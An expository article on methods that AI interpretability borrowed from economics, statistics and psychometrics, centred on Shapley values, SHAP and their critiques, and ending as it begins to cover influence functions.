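# Methods imported into AI interpretability from economics, statistics and the social sciences

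## The questions asked of neural networks and what borrowing a method involves

Interpretability research explains why a trained AI model produces its outputs, in terms of its inputs, its training data or its internal parts. The related field of evaluation uses tests to measure what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers in both fields took many of their methods from older disciplines. Game theory provided a rule for dividing a payoff among players, and statistics provided a way to find the data points that strongly affect a regression. The analysis of intermediate causes came from psychology and epidemiology, the natural experiment came from labour economics, and the theory of what conclusions a test score can support came from psychometrics, the science of mental testing.

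These methods became useful because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour by hand. Engineers choose the training procedure, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this determines how a model learns, not what it learns. Training a large model produces billions of numbers that anyone with access to the model can read, but they have no labels explaining what they do.

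### How a language model turns text into a prediction

Most of the models researchers now study are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. To write a paragraph, software picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

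The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. "Dursley", for example, might be split into "D", "urs" and "ley". The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it begins by replacing each token in the text with its row. From then on, each position in the text has its own list of numbers, called a vector. In Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector holds 4,096 numbers.

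The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights for that position and every earlier one. The weights sum to one, and the head adds information from those positions to the current one in proportion to their weights. No position receives information from later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text.

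The feed-forward part, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes while processing an input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

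After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, which gives one score per token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is roughly the starting vector plus the contributions of every head and feed-forward block. Barez and colleagues treat this additivity as one of the main reasons transformers suit part-by-part analysis. It also makes it seem natural to ask, as economists do of joint products, how much of the output should be credited to each contributor.

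### Four questions

Suppose a model gives a wrong dose when a user asks about a drug. Researchers might ask which words in the prompt influenced the answer. They might also ask which training documents did, in the sense that the answer would have been different without them, or which attention heads or neurons contributed to the error. If the same model had scored 90% on a medical exam, someone should also ask what that score meant.

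Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that questions about inputs, training examples and internal parts have the same form. In each case, researchers score a list of candidates for their contribution to a single output. They also use the same techniques: remove or alter a candidate and see what changes, compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the candidate, or fit a simple linear model that imitates the network. The computation required differs a great deal. Blanking out a word or overwriting a neuron takes one more run of the model, while actually removing a training document means training the model again. With *n* documents there are 2ⁿ possible subsets to train on, so nearly all practical work on training data relies on approximations.

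The question about the exam score is different because it concerns the test as much as the model. It is also the question psychometricians have worked on longest.

Work on these questions often uses benchmarks and probes. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is French, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, though the network may not use it.

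A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* with two attention heads from a toy model. In their example, the text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mr D". The first head records at each position which token came before it, so the position holding "urs" has a record of "D". A head in a later layer, working at the final "D", attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "urs".

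A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers began using it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hope the features will be easier to name.

### Estimand, estimator and identification

Much of what the older disciplines offered is a set of distinctions, which are easiest to see in an example that doesn't involve neural networks. Suppose a town offers a free training course and wants to know whether the course raises wages. A year later, the people who enrolled earn more than those who did not. But keener workers were more likely to enrol, and they might have earned more anyway.

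The estimand is the quantity the town wants, the average difference between what people who took the course earned and what they would have earned without it. Economists write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | W = 1], where Y(1) is a person's earnings with the course, Y(0) is their earnings without it, and W = 1 marks those who enrolled. The estimator is the procedure that produces a number from data, such as subtracting one group's average wage from the other's. Identification, the step between them, is the set of assumptions under which the available data determine the estimand uniquely.

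The problem here is that nobody observes Y(0) for people who enrolled. The wages of people who did not enrol can stand in for it only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, enrolment was unrelated to what they would have earned without the course. There must also be comparable people who did not enrol. The first condition probably fails because keenness is not recorded. Surveying a million workers would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Allocating places by lottery would help, because who got in would then not depend on keenness.

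Economists have a real case in which they can check a method's answer against an experiment. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme in the United States gave job training to randomly chosen participants from groups with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether the non-experimental methods of the day could reproduce the experiment's result and found that they mostly could not. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) returns to the data. In the sample of men that researchers use most often, with 185 in training and 260 controls, the experimental estimate is that training raised 1978 earnings by $1,794. If men from two national surveys replace the random controls, a simple comparison of averages makes training appear to have reduced earnings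 by $8,497 or $15,204, depending on the survey.

The bias was in the opposite direction from the one in the town. Men in the surveys had earned around $14,000 and $19,000 on average in 1975, compared with roughly $1,500 for the trainees. Following the trainees over time could also have been misleading. *Labour by Design* (2022) describes Ashenfelter's dip, in which trainees' earnings tend to fall shortly before they join a programme, so part of any later rise may be a return to normal.

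Modern estimators adjust for characteristics such as age, schooling and past earnings, and with one of the surveys several of them come close to the experimental benchmark of $1,794. Imbens and Xu then ran the same estimators on earnings from 1975, before the training took place, so the correct estimate was zero. On survey data, every estimator returned a large negative number. The close match to the benchmark therefore did not show that the adjustment had removed the bias. Without the experiment, a researcher would have had no way to know which estimates to believe.

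*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, likewise asks sociologists to define the quantity that each quantitative study aims to estimate, its estimand, without reference to any statistical model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this requirement to neural networks in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. A probe trained on a layer's activations estimates how well refusal can be predicted from them. Overwriting those activations and counting refusals estimates how much the change alters the model's behaviour. Reporting the first quantity as if it were the second is a mismatch between estimand and claim, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists among the basic failures of interpretability research.

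### Judging an import

A formula returns a number whatever a researcher feeds into it, so the fact that a borrowed tool runs on a neural network is weak evidence that it belongs there. Four checks do better:

1. What question did the tool answer in its home discipline?
2. What plays each role in the new setting?
3. Which of the tool's assumptions still hold there?
4. What did researchers learn with it that they did not know before?

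In economics, the job-training experiment tested whether a course raises earnings. In a neural network, the prompt might correspond to the worker, an overwritten activation to the course, and the probability of a particular next token to earnings.

Some assumptions are then easier to meet than in economics. The researcher sets the activation directly, so there is no self-selection into treatment, as there is when keen workers choose to be treated. The researcher can also run the same prompt with and without the change and observe both Y(1) and Y(0), which a labour economist cannot do for the same worker.

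It is also harder to assume that the intervention leaves its subject in a normal state. A worker who has taken a course is still an ordinary worker, but overwriting an activation may give it a value that the network never produces on its own. For example, Rai and colleagues note that if a component's activations all lie on a circle, replacing one with their average puts it at the centre, where no real activation falls. A change in the output might then be due mostly to the unusual value rather than to the loss of the component's normal function.

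The last check is the hardest to pass, and I think it matters most to a reader deciding whether to care, because a tool can pass the other three and still reveal only what a quick look at the model's outputs would have shown.

AI researchers can also adopt a tool without the practices that made it trustworthy. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) makes this point about mental testing, which gained credibility through decades of refining constructs, analysing items and arguing over validity, rather than through any single test.

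### A short chronology

The years below show when researchers began using each tool in work on AI models. The years for the Shapley value, influence functions and mediation analysis come from Zhang and colleagues.

- 2016: item response theory, which infers ability from patterns of right and wrong answers, for language-processing tests.
- 2017: the Shapley value, from game theory (1953), for dividing a prediction among its inputs.
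- 2017: influence functions, from regression statistics (1980), for tracing a prediction to training examples.
- 2019: the Shapley value again, for valuing training examples.
- 2020: causal mediation analysis, for neurons and attention heads.
- 2021: construct validity, for the claims that people rest on benchmark scores.
- 2023: psychometric testing of language models' psychological attributes.
- 2024: difference-in-differences, from labour economics, for memorisation of training text.
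- 2024: standard errors, for benchmark scores.
- 2026: the econometric custom of stating identification assumptions, which Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, urge on interpretability researchers.

Contact with psychometrics goes back further than the list suggests. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) traces its conceptual origins to the 1950s. Computer scientists, rather than researchers from the tools' home disciplines, imported most of these tools.

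## The Shapley value: dividing a prediction among its inputs

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among the people who earned it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can gain by working together and how they might share it. AI researchers use the same rule to divide a model's prediction among its inputs. A bank can use it, for example, to estimate how much of an applicant's risk score came from income and how much from debt.

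### Shapley's problem and his solution

Shapley's setting has n players and a value function v, which gives the payoff that each group of players, or coalition, could obtain by itself. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one, so a sharing rule has to turn 2ⁿ numbers into n shares. The amount a player adds to the payoff by joining depends on who has already joined, so the rule can't simply give each player that amount. For example, if only pairs of gloves have value, a player with a left glove adds nothing to an empty coalition but adds the value of a pair when joining a player with a right glove.

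Shapley's solution was to average over every order in which the players could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is player i's share, the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the value player i adds by joining S. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

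Suppose a loan model's predicted risk of default is 0.10 with nothing known about the applicant, 0.30 with income known, 0.20 with debt known and 0.60 with both. Two inputs can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income, then debt | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income receives 0.30 and debt 0.20. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.60.

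Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games and pool the payoffs, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

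The game-theory concept of a dividend helps explain why these conditions allow only one way to divide the prediction. A coalition's dividend is the value it creates beyond what the smaller groups within it already create. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes dividends for readers in machine learning. Income alone has a dividend of 0.20 and debt alone has 0.10. The pair's dividend is 0.20, which is what remains of 0.60 after subtracting the starting 0.10 and the two individual dividends. Efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition require each dividend to be split equally among the members of its coalition, and additivity lets us sum the results. Income therefore gets its own 0.20 plus half of the pair's 0.20, for a total of 0.30, as before.

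Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite a standard game theory textbook that calls it mathematically convenient and much less innocent than the others. Additivity has a clear meaning when the same partners run two business ventures, but for predictions its meaning is clear mainly when the model is a sum or average of smaller models, as a random forest is.

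### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians met the same problem in regression. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain. When predictors are correlated, the rise in R² from adding one depends on which others are already in the equation. In a 1980 textbook, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold averaged each predictor's rise over all the orders in which the predictors could be added, and William Kruskal argued for similar averaging in 1987. In 2001 Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the Shapley value by name, with the predictors as players and R² as the payoff. The method needs a regression for every subset of predictors, which means about a million regressions for 20 predictors.

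Those shares describe a predictor's importance across a whole dataset. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the Shapley value to explain single predictions, seven years before the date usually given for its arrival in work on AI models. Their payoff was the model's output for one case. They avoided retraining the model by averaging its output over all possible values of the missing inputs, weighting each value equally. In later work they drew those values from the training data instead.

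Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2017. They noticed that six existing methods produced explanations of the same form, a base value plus one number per input. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Building on a 1985 theorem by Peyton Young, they proved that only Shapley values combine this form with three properties: the numbers add up to the prediction, missing inputs receive zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every coalition. In 2019 other researchers applied the formula to training examples, treating each example as a player.

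The proof would have had less effect without a way to do the arithmetic. Thirty inputs have more than a billion coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method, Kernel SHAP, turns the calculation into a regression:

1. Choose some coalitions, and write each as a row of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are present.
2. For each coalition, fill in the absent inputs from background data, run the model and average the outputs. This gives an estimate of v(S).
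3. Regress v(S) on the ones and zeros, giving each coalition the weight (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ], where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size.

The regression coefficients are the Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the fitted line must match both exactly. In the loan example, this fixes the base value at 0.10 and makes the two coefficients add up to 0.50. The single-input coalitions have equal weights, so the least-squares income coefficient is the b that minimises (b − 0.20)² + (0.40 − b)². This gives b = 0.30, as before.

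With ten inputs, a coalition of one carries 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions get the most weight because they show most clearly what one input does, either by itself or when added to almost all the others. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) explains that the regression returns exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition and approximate values when it includes only a sample. Lundberg and Lee found in simulations that a small fraction of the coalitions could be enough.

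Little of this was new to game theorists. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) lists several earlier works that fitted additive models to cooperative games by weighted least squares. While preparing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation. Their contribution was to see that this formulation made the Shapley value usable on any predictive model.

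Integrated Gradients, another method from 2017, rests on a relative of the Shapley value that Shapley developed with the economist Robert Aumann. Economists use the Aumann-Shapley rule to share the cost of producing several goods at once. The rule increases all quantities together in proportion, instead of adding players one at a time, and charges each good for its marginal cost along the way. For a neural network, the quantities are inputs such as pixel values, which move in a straight line from a baseline x′ (often a black image) to the actual input x:

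IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

These scores also add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Calculating them requires only gradients, which take little compute in a neural network, so the method suits images with thousands of pixels.

### What it means for an input to be missing

Shapley took the value function as given. Two firms can estimate what each would earn alone, but a loan model usually needs a number in every column, so its prediction without the debt column may be undefined. The researcher has to decide what a missing input means. The axioms don't help with this decision, and a sharing rule cannot correct a badly chosen value function. Il Idrissi and colleagues stress that the axioms govern only how coalition values combine into shares, and they consider the choice of value function the most important one in the whole procedure.

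Two answers dominate. The marginal value function keeps the known inputs fixed and draws the missing ones from the whole dataset:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws the missing inputs only from cases that match the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

For an applicant with a low income, the marginal function sometimes fills in a millionaire's mortgage, while the conditional function fills in only the debts of people with similar incomes.

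The difference is largest when one input copies another. Suppose a model's output is x₁ alone, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the dataset. The average of x₁ is 0, and both inputs equal 1 in the case being explained.

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to x₁ and x₂ | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

The two functions differ only in the value they assign to knowing x₂ alone. The marginal function assigns it no value because the model doesn't use x₂, while the conditional function assigns it full value because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁. Each division satisfies all four axioms for the game defined by its own function.

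Supporters of the marginal function want explanations that are "true to the model". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued in 2020 that filling in the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones corresponds to an intervention, in which someone sets an input and leaves everything else unchanged. If changing x₂ would never change the output, giving x₂ credit seems wrong. An applicant who worked to improve x₂ because of such an explanation would be wasting the effort.

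The other camp wants explanations that are "true to the data". Its best argument is that filling in features independently can create impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose third column is the product of the other two. Filling in the third column independently almost always breaks that relationship, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models that discriminated against people in real cases but not in the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, and the explanations made the models look fair. The conditional function can also reveal proxies. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for race, the conditional function can give race some of the credit even though the model does not use race directly.

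Conditional values have a practical drawback because they require estimates of how every set of missing inputs varies with every set of known ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists this as a disadvantage compared with marginal values, but describes the debate between the two as still open.

The scores can also change with how a dataset records its information. Suppose the bank adds a second debt column that repeats the first in another currency. No applicant's prediction changes, but under the conditional function, Kumar and colleagues' formulas now give income a share of 0.33 in the loan example, up from 0.30. The two debt columns together get 0.17, down from 0.20 for the single column. An auditor who counts a sensitive attribute and its proxy as separate inputs may therefore get different scores from one who merges them.

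*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. Its examples are credit risk, where fidelity to the model matters because applicants want to know what would change the decision, and biology, where researchers care about relationships in the data. This seems right, and it means that much of the dispute is about which of two quantities to estimate. The marginal function concerns what the model does with an input, and the conditional function concerns what the input reveals about the output. The marginal function still has the problem of impossible inputs, even when there is good reason to use it.

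Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP scores with the conditional function but simplified the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, so Kernel SHAP computes marginal values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal version now dominates in research and in the most common software, and that SHAP's creators later endorsed it.

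Methods outside the Shapley family require equivalent choices about baselines and perturbations, and their results often conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Credit is a poor guide to action

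People who receive an explanation often want to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues show with a one-input model how a Shapley value can mislead them. Let the output be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average output is then 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x receives a credit of +2. This output is the maximum, so any change to x would lower it, but the positive credit could easily lead that person to conclude that a higher x would raise it further.

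Kumar and colleagues raise another difficulty with models that multiply their inputs. If two inputs are independent and average zero, each receives an equal share of the output, even when one is 10 and the other 0.1. This is less damaging, because neither factor produces anything without the other, as with the two gloves, and an equal split is a reasonable way to divide credit. But the scores can't be used to tell which factor is unusually large. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP computes and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

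In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) formalized the complaint about action as a theorem. The main idea is visible with a single input, where efficiency alone fixes the score at f(x) minus the average of f. Two functions can have the same value at x even though one is rising there and the other is falling, and the falling one can be adjusted far from x until their averages also match. Both functions then have the same score at x, so nobody can tell from the score whether to increase or decrease the input.

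The theorem extends this to many inputs and to every method with two properties. One is efficiency, which the paper calls completeness. The other is a form of linearity: when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would have had by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a user looks at the score and decides between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near x, such as "rising" and "falling". Across all the models that fit each hypothesis, the inequality is

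specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin flip does equally well. The theorem assumes that the model class can represent the bent functions, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the background data extend beyond the neighbourhood of x. It does not apply to linear models, for which SHAP recovers the right direction.

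A worst case may be rare in practice, since training might never produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they varied one feature within 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the scores. They tested whether someone could use the scores to tell which direction would raise the output, and to tell whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

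A user with a precise question about the model can often answer it by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs could test whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an X-ray classifier. The test would never give a false alarm and would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

These results show that Shapley values are a poor guide to what happens when someone changes an input slightly, although much published work interprets them that way. The results do not show that Shapley values divide credit incorrectly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a stronger criticism of scores for single inputs, arguing that they fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. Scores for whole groups of inputs can succeed on these functions.

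### Credit for inputs that seem irrelevant

Logicians have also criticized Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva constructed cases in which an input that matters for a prediction scores zero and one that does not matter scores higher. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they proved that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Under their strict definition, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction.

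Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand. With one choice of its free parameter, the model has these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, x₁ = 1, so the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. Yet the Shapley value of x₁ is zero. The average output is 0.75 with neither input known, 1 with only x₁ known, 1.25 with only x₂ known and 1 with both known. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25. These changes cancel, so x₂ gets the full 0.25 difference between the prediction and the initial average.

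The SHAP scores are correct for the quantity they measure, since learning that x₂ = 1 does raise the expected output when x₁ is unknown. But most people who see a score of zero will conclude that the input did not matter. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of expected outputs as the value function, not to Shapley's sharing rule, and replace that function with one based on logic. For instance, a set of inputs can be worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not, much as a coalition in a parliament is worth 1 if it has enough votes to win. The same sharing rule then gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, which is a sensible answer to whether each input mattered.

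Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, found a related failure that arises with either marginal or conditional values. A model might use one formula for private borrowers and another for businesses. A private borrower's prediction then uses only the first formula, but the Shapley calculation includes coalitions in which the type of borrower is missing, and there it averages over both formulas. Inputs that only the business formula uses can therefore receive credit for a private borrower's prediction, even when the inputs are independent and the arithmetic is exact.

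The statisticians' critique concerns importance across a population instead of single predictions. In *Feature Importance* (2023), Verdinelli and Wasserman compared the Shapley value with a simpler measure, LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which is how much accuracy falls when a model is refitted without the input of interest. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that Shapley values are much more complicated and computationally demanding, and "have little to offer beyond LOCO". *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the smaller models that omit some of the other inputs. Nobody would use most of those models to make predictions, and the average can be hard to interpret.

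In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on one input, then added a second input that had a correlation of 0.6 with the first but no effect of its own. Because of the extra models, the Shapley value still gave the second input some importance. With R² as the payoff, the second input explains 0.6² = 36% of the variance by itself and nothing once the first is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 18%. Its LOCO score is zero, which is the better answer for a scientist choosing which variables to study.

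Overlap also causes problems for LOCO. If two columns are exact copies, removing either one doesn't make the predictions worse, so both score zero, even if they contain the only useful information in the dataset. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose corrections meant to remove the influence of correlation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues think whether to remove it depends on the purpose. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area overlap as predictors of its price. Someone looking for unique information may want to discount both, while someone who only wants good predictors may not.

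### A test with fraud analysts

Most of these arguments are about what a score should mean. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of value function matters to people making decisions. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and real card payments.

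The experiment compared eight value functions. Three filled in missing inputs without using the distribution of the data, one with zeros, one with averages, and one with random values from a fixed range. Three drew on the data. These were the marginal function, the conditional function, and a "joint-marginal" version that fills in every missing input independently of all the others. The last two used cases with particular outcomes for comparison. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network to approximate the Shapley values for all eight, so that differences in software would not affect the results.

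Participants saw the model's risk score and a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values, along with short verbal reasons, such as that the applicant's age was high. They judged whether the case was risky and reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear. The order was random, participants did not know which version they were seeing, and some cases had no explanation, as a control.

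The researchers report the effects as odds ratios. For accuracy, the ratio is the odds of a correct decision with an explanation divided by the odds without one, adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the participant's experience. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Clarity has no control condition, so its ratios compare each version with the average.

| Value function | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
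| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |

None of the eight versions produced a statistically reliable change in accuracy, but people's confidence in their decisions rose with all of them, which is a bad combination in fraud detection. For some versions, the rise in confidence could be chance. The clearest increases came from the conditional function, the version with average values and one of the outcome-based versions.

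The accuracy estimates are imprecise, however. The joint-marginal result has a standard error of 0.23, so it is consistent with anything from a modest decrease to an increase of around 70% in the odds of being correct. The study also included only five professionals, so it is weaker evidence about experienced analysts than about people in general.

The audit gives clearer evidence about the benchmarks that researchers use in place of people. One common benchmark rewards explanations that concentrate on a few inputs, on the assumption that short explanations are easier to understand. Another restores inputs in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's certainty recovers. One of the outcome-based versions scored best on both, yet participants found it more confusing than average. Across cases, participants tended to have less confidence when explanations concentrated on fewer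 inputs. A researcher could not have used the benchmark scores to predict how people would respond.

### Repairs since 2025

Some recent work uses cooperative game theory without Shapley's rule. Il Idrissi and colleagues argue that efficiency is the only axiom explanations need, since it ensures that the scores add up to the quantity of interest. Requiring only efficiency allows two large families of alternatives. The first gives some arrival orders more weight than others, for example by having causes arrive before their effects. If x₁ in the earlier example is known to cause its copy x₂, then x₁ always arrives first and receives all the credit, even under the conditional function. The second family divides each coalition's dividend unequally among its members.

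Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the gain with a rule called proportional marginal effects. Their model is the sum of two inputs and doesn't use a third, which has correlation ρ with the first. The unused input's Shapley value is ρ²/4 of the output's variance, or 9% when ρ = 0.6. The proportional rule assigns zero to the unused input and half of the variance to each of the others. Unlike the Shapley value, the proportional rule isn't additive, but few people explaining a prediction will need that property.

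For local explanations, Amoukou and Brunel instead sort cases into groups in which the same inputs matter, compute LOCO scores within each group, and give every member its group's scores. For the model with two lending formulas, private borrowers and businesses could then get separate explanations.

Analysts often rank inputs by averaging their absolute SHAP scores over a dataset, but until recently they had no valid confidence intervals for those averages. The usual calculation substitutes a fitted model for the true relationship between inputs and outcome, and the model's errors bias the result. In October 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues published estimators with correction terms that cancel the main part of this bias. The graph of the absolute value function has a corner at zero, where the standard mathematics fails, so they replaced the corner with a smooth curve that fits it more closely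 as the sample grows. Analysts can now check whether the gap between two inputs in a ranking is larger than sampling error. The intervals describe importance in the population rather than the workings of one deployed model, and they use the marginal value function, so they don't settle the earlier dispute.

Sarpong and Commey propose an easier step, a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attribution scores. Researchers would use it to state the assumptions behind their scores, such as the value function and the baseline. Readers could then at least tell what the scores measure.

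Most of the evidence so far comes from tables with at most a few dozen columns, and the same problems are harder in language models. A 30-word prompt has more than a billion coalitions of words. There is also no standard way to represent a missing word. A researcher can delete it, replace it with a neutral marker or sample a plausible substitute. Deleting "not" from "the drug is not safe" reverses the meaning but leaves an ordinary sentence, while deleting "safe" leaves a fragment.

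TokenSHAP (Goldshmidt and Horovicz, 2024) estimates the Shapley value of each word in a prompt by sampling versions of the prompt with some words removed. Its value function is the similarity between the model's reply to the shortened prompt and its reply to the full one. A high score therefore means that including the word tends to bring the reply closer to the full prompt's reply, whether or not that reply is true.

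## Influence functions: tracing a prediction to training examples

An influence function measures how much an estimate would change if one data point counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed it to find the points an estimate depends on. AI researchers now use it to work out which training examples led a model to a particular output, a task called training-data attribution.

### Outliers and regression diagnostics

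Frank Hampel published the influence function in 1974. He worked in robust statistics, the search for estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, which have a mean of 4 and a median of 2.5. If someone mistypes the 10 as 1,000, the mean rises to 251.5 but the median stays at 2.5. An observation's influence on the mean grows without limit as the observation becomes more extreme, but its influence on the median is limited.

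To calculate the influence of the 10 on the mean, give it an adjustable weight w and leave the other numbers at weight 1:

mean = (6 + 10w) / (3 + w)

At w = 1 the mean is 4, and at w = 0 it is 2, so dropping the 10 changes the mean by −2. The influence approximation extends the slope at w = 1, which is 1.5, as a straight line, so it predicts a change of −1.5. It falls short because the curve gets steeper as w approaches zero. In general, dropping a point changes the mean by the point's distance from the mean divided by n − 1, while the approximation divides by n. With 1,000 points, the two differ by 0.1%.

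In the late 1970s and early 1980s, R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed similar diagnostics for regression, where one unusual row can pull the fitted line towards itself. Their datasets were small (one from 1980 had 24 rows), so an analyst could refit the regression leaving out one row at a time and check the formula against the exact answer.

### Koh and Liang's translation

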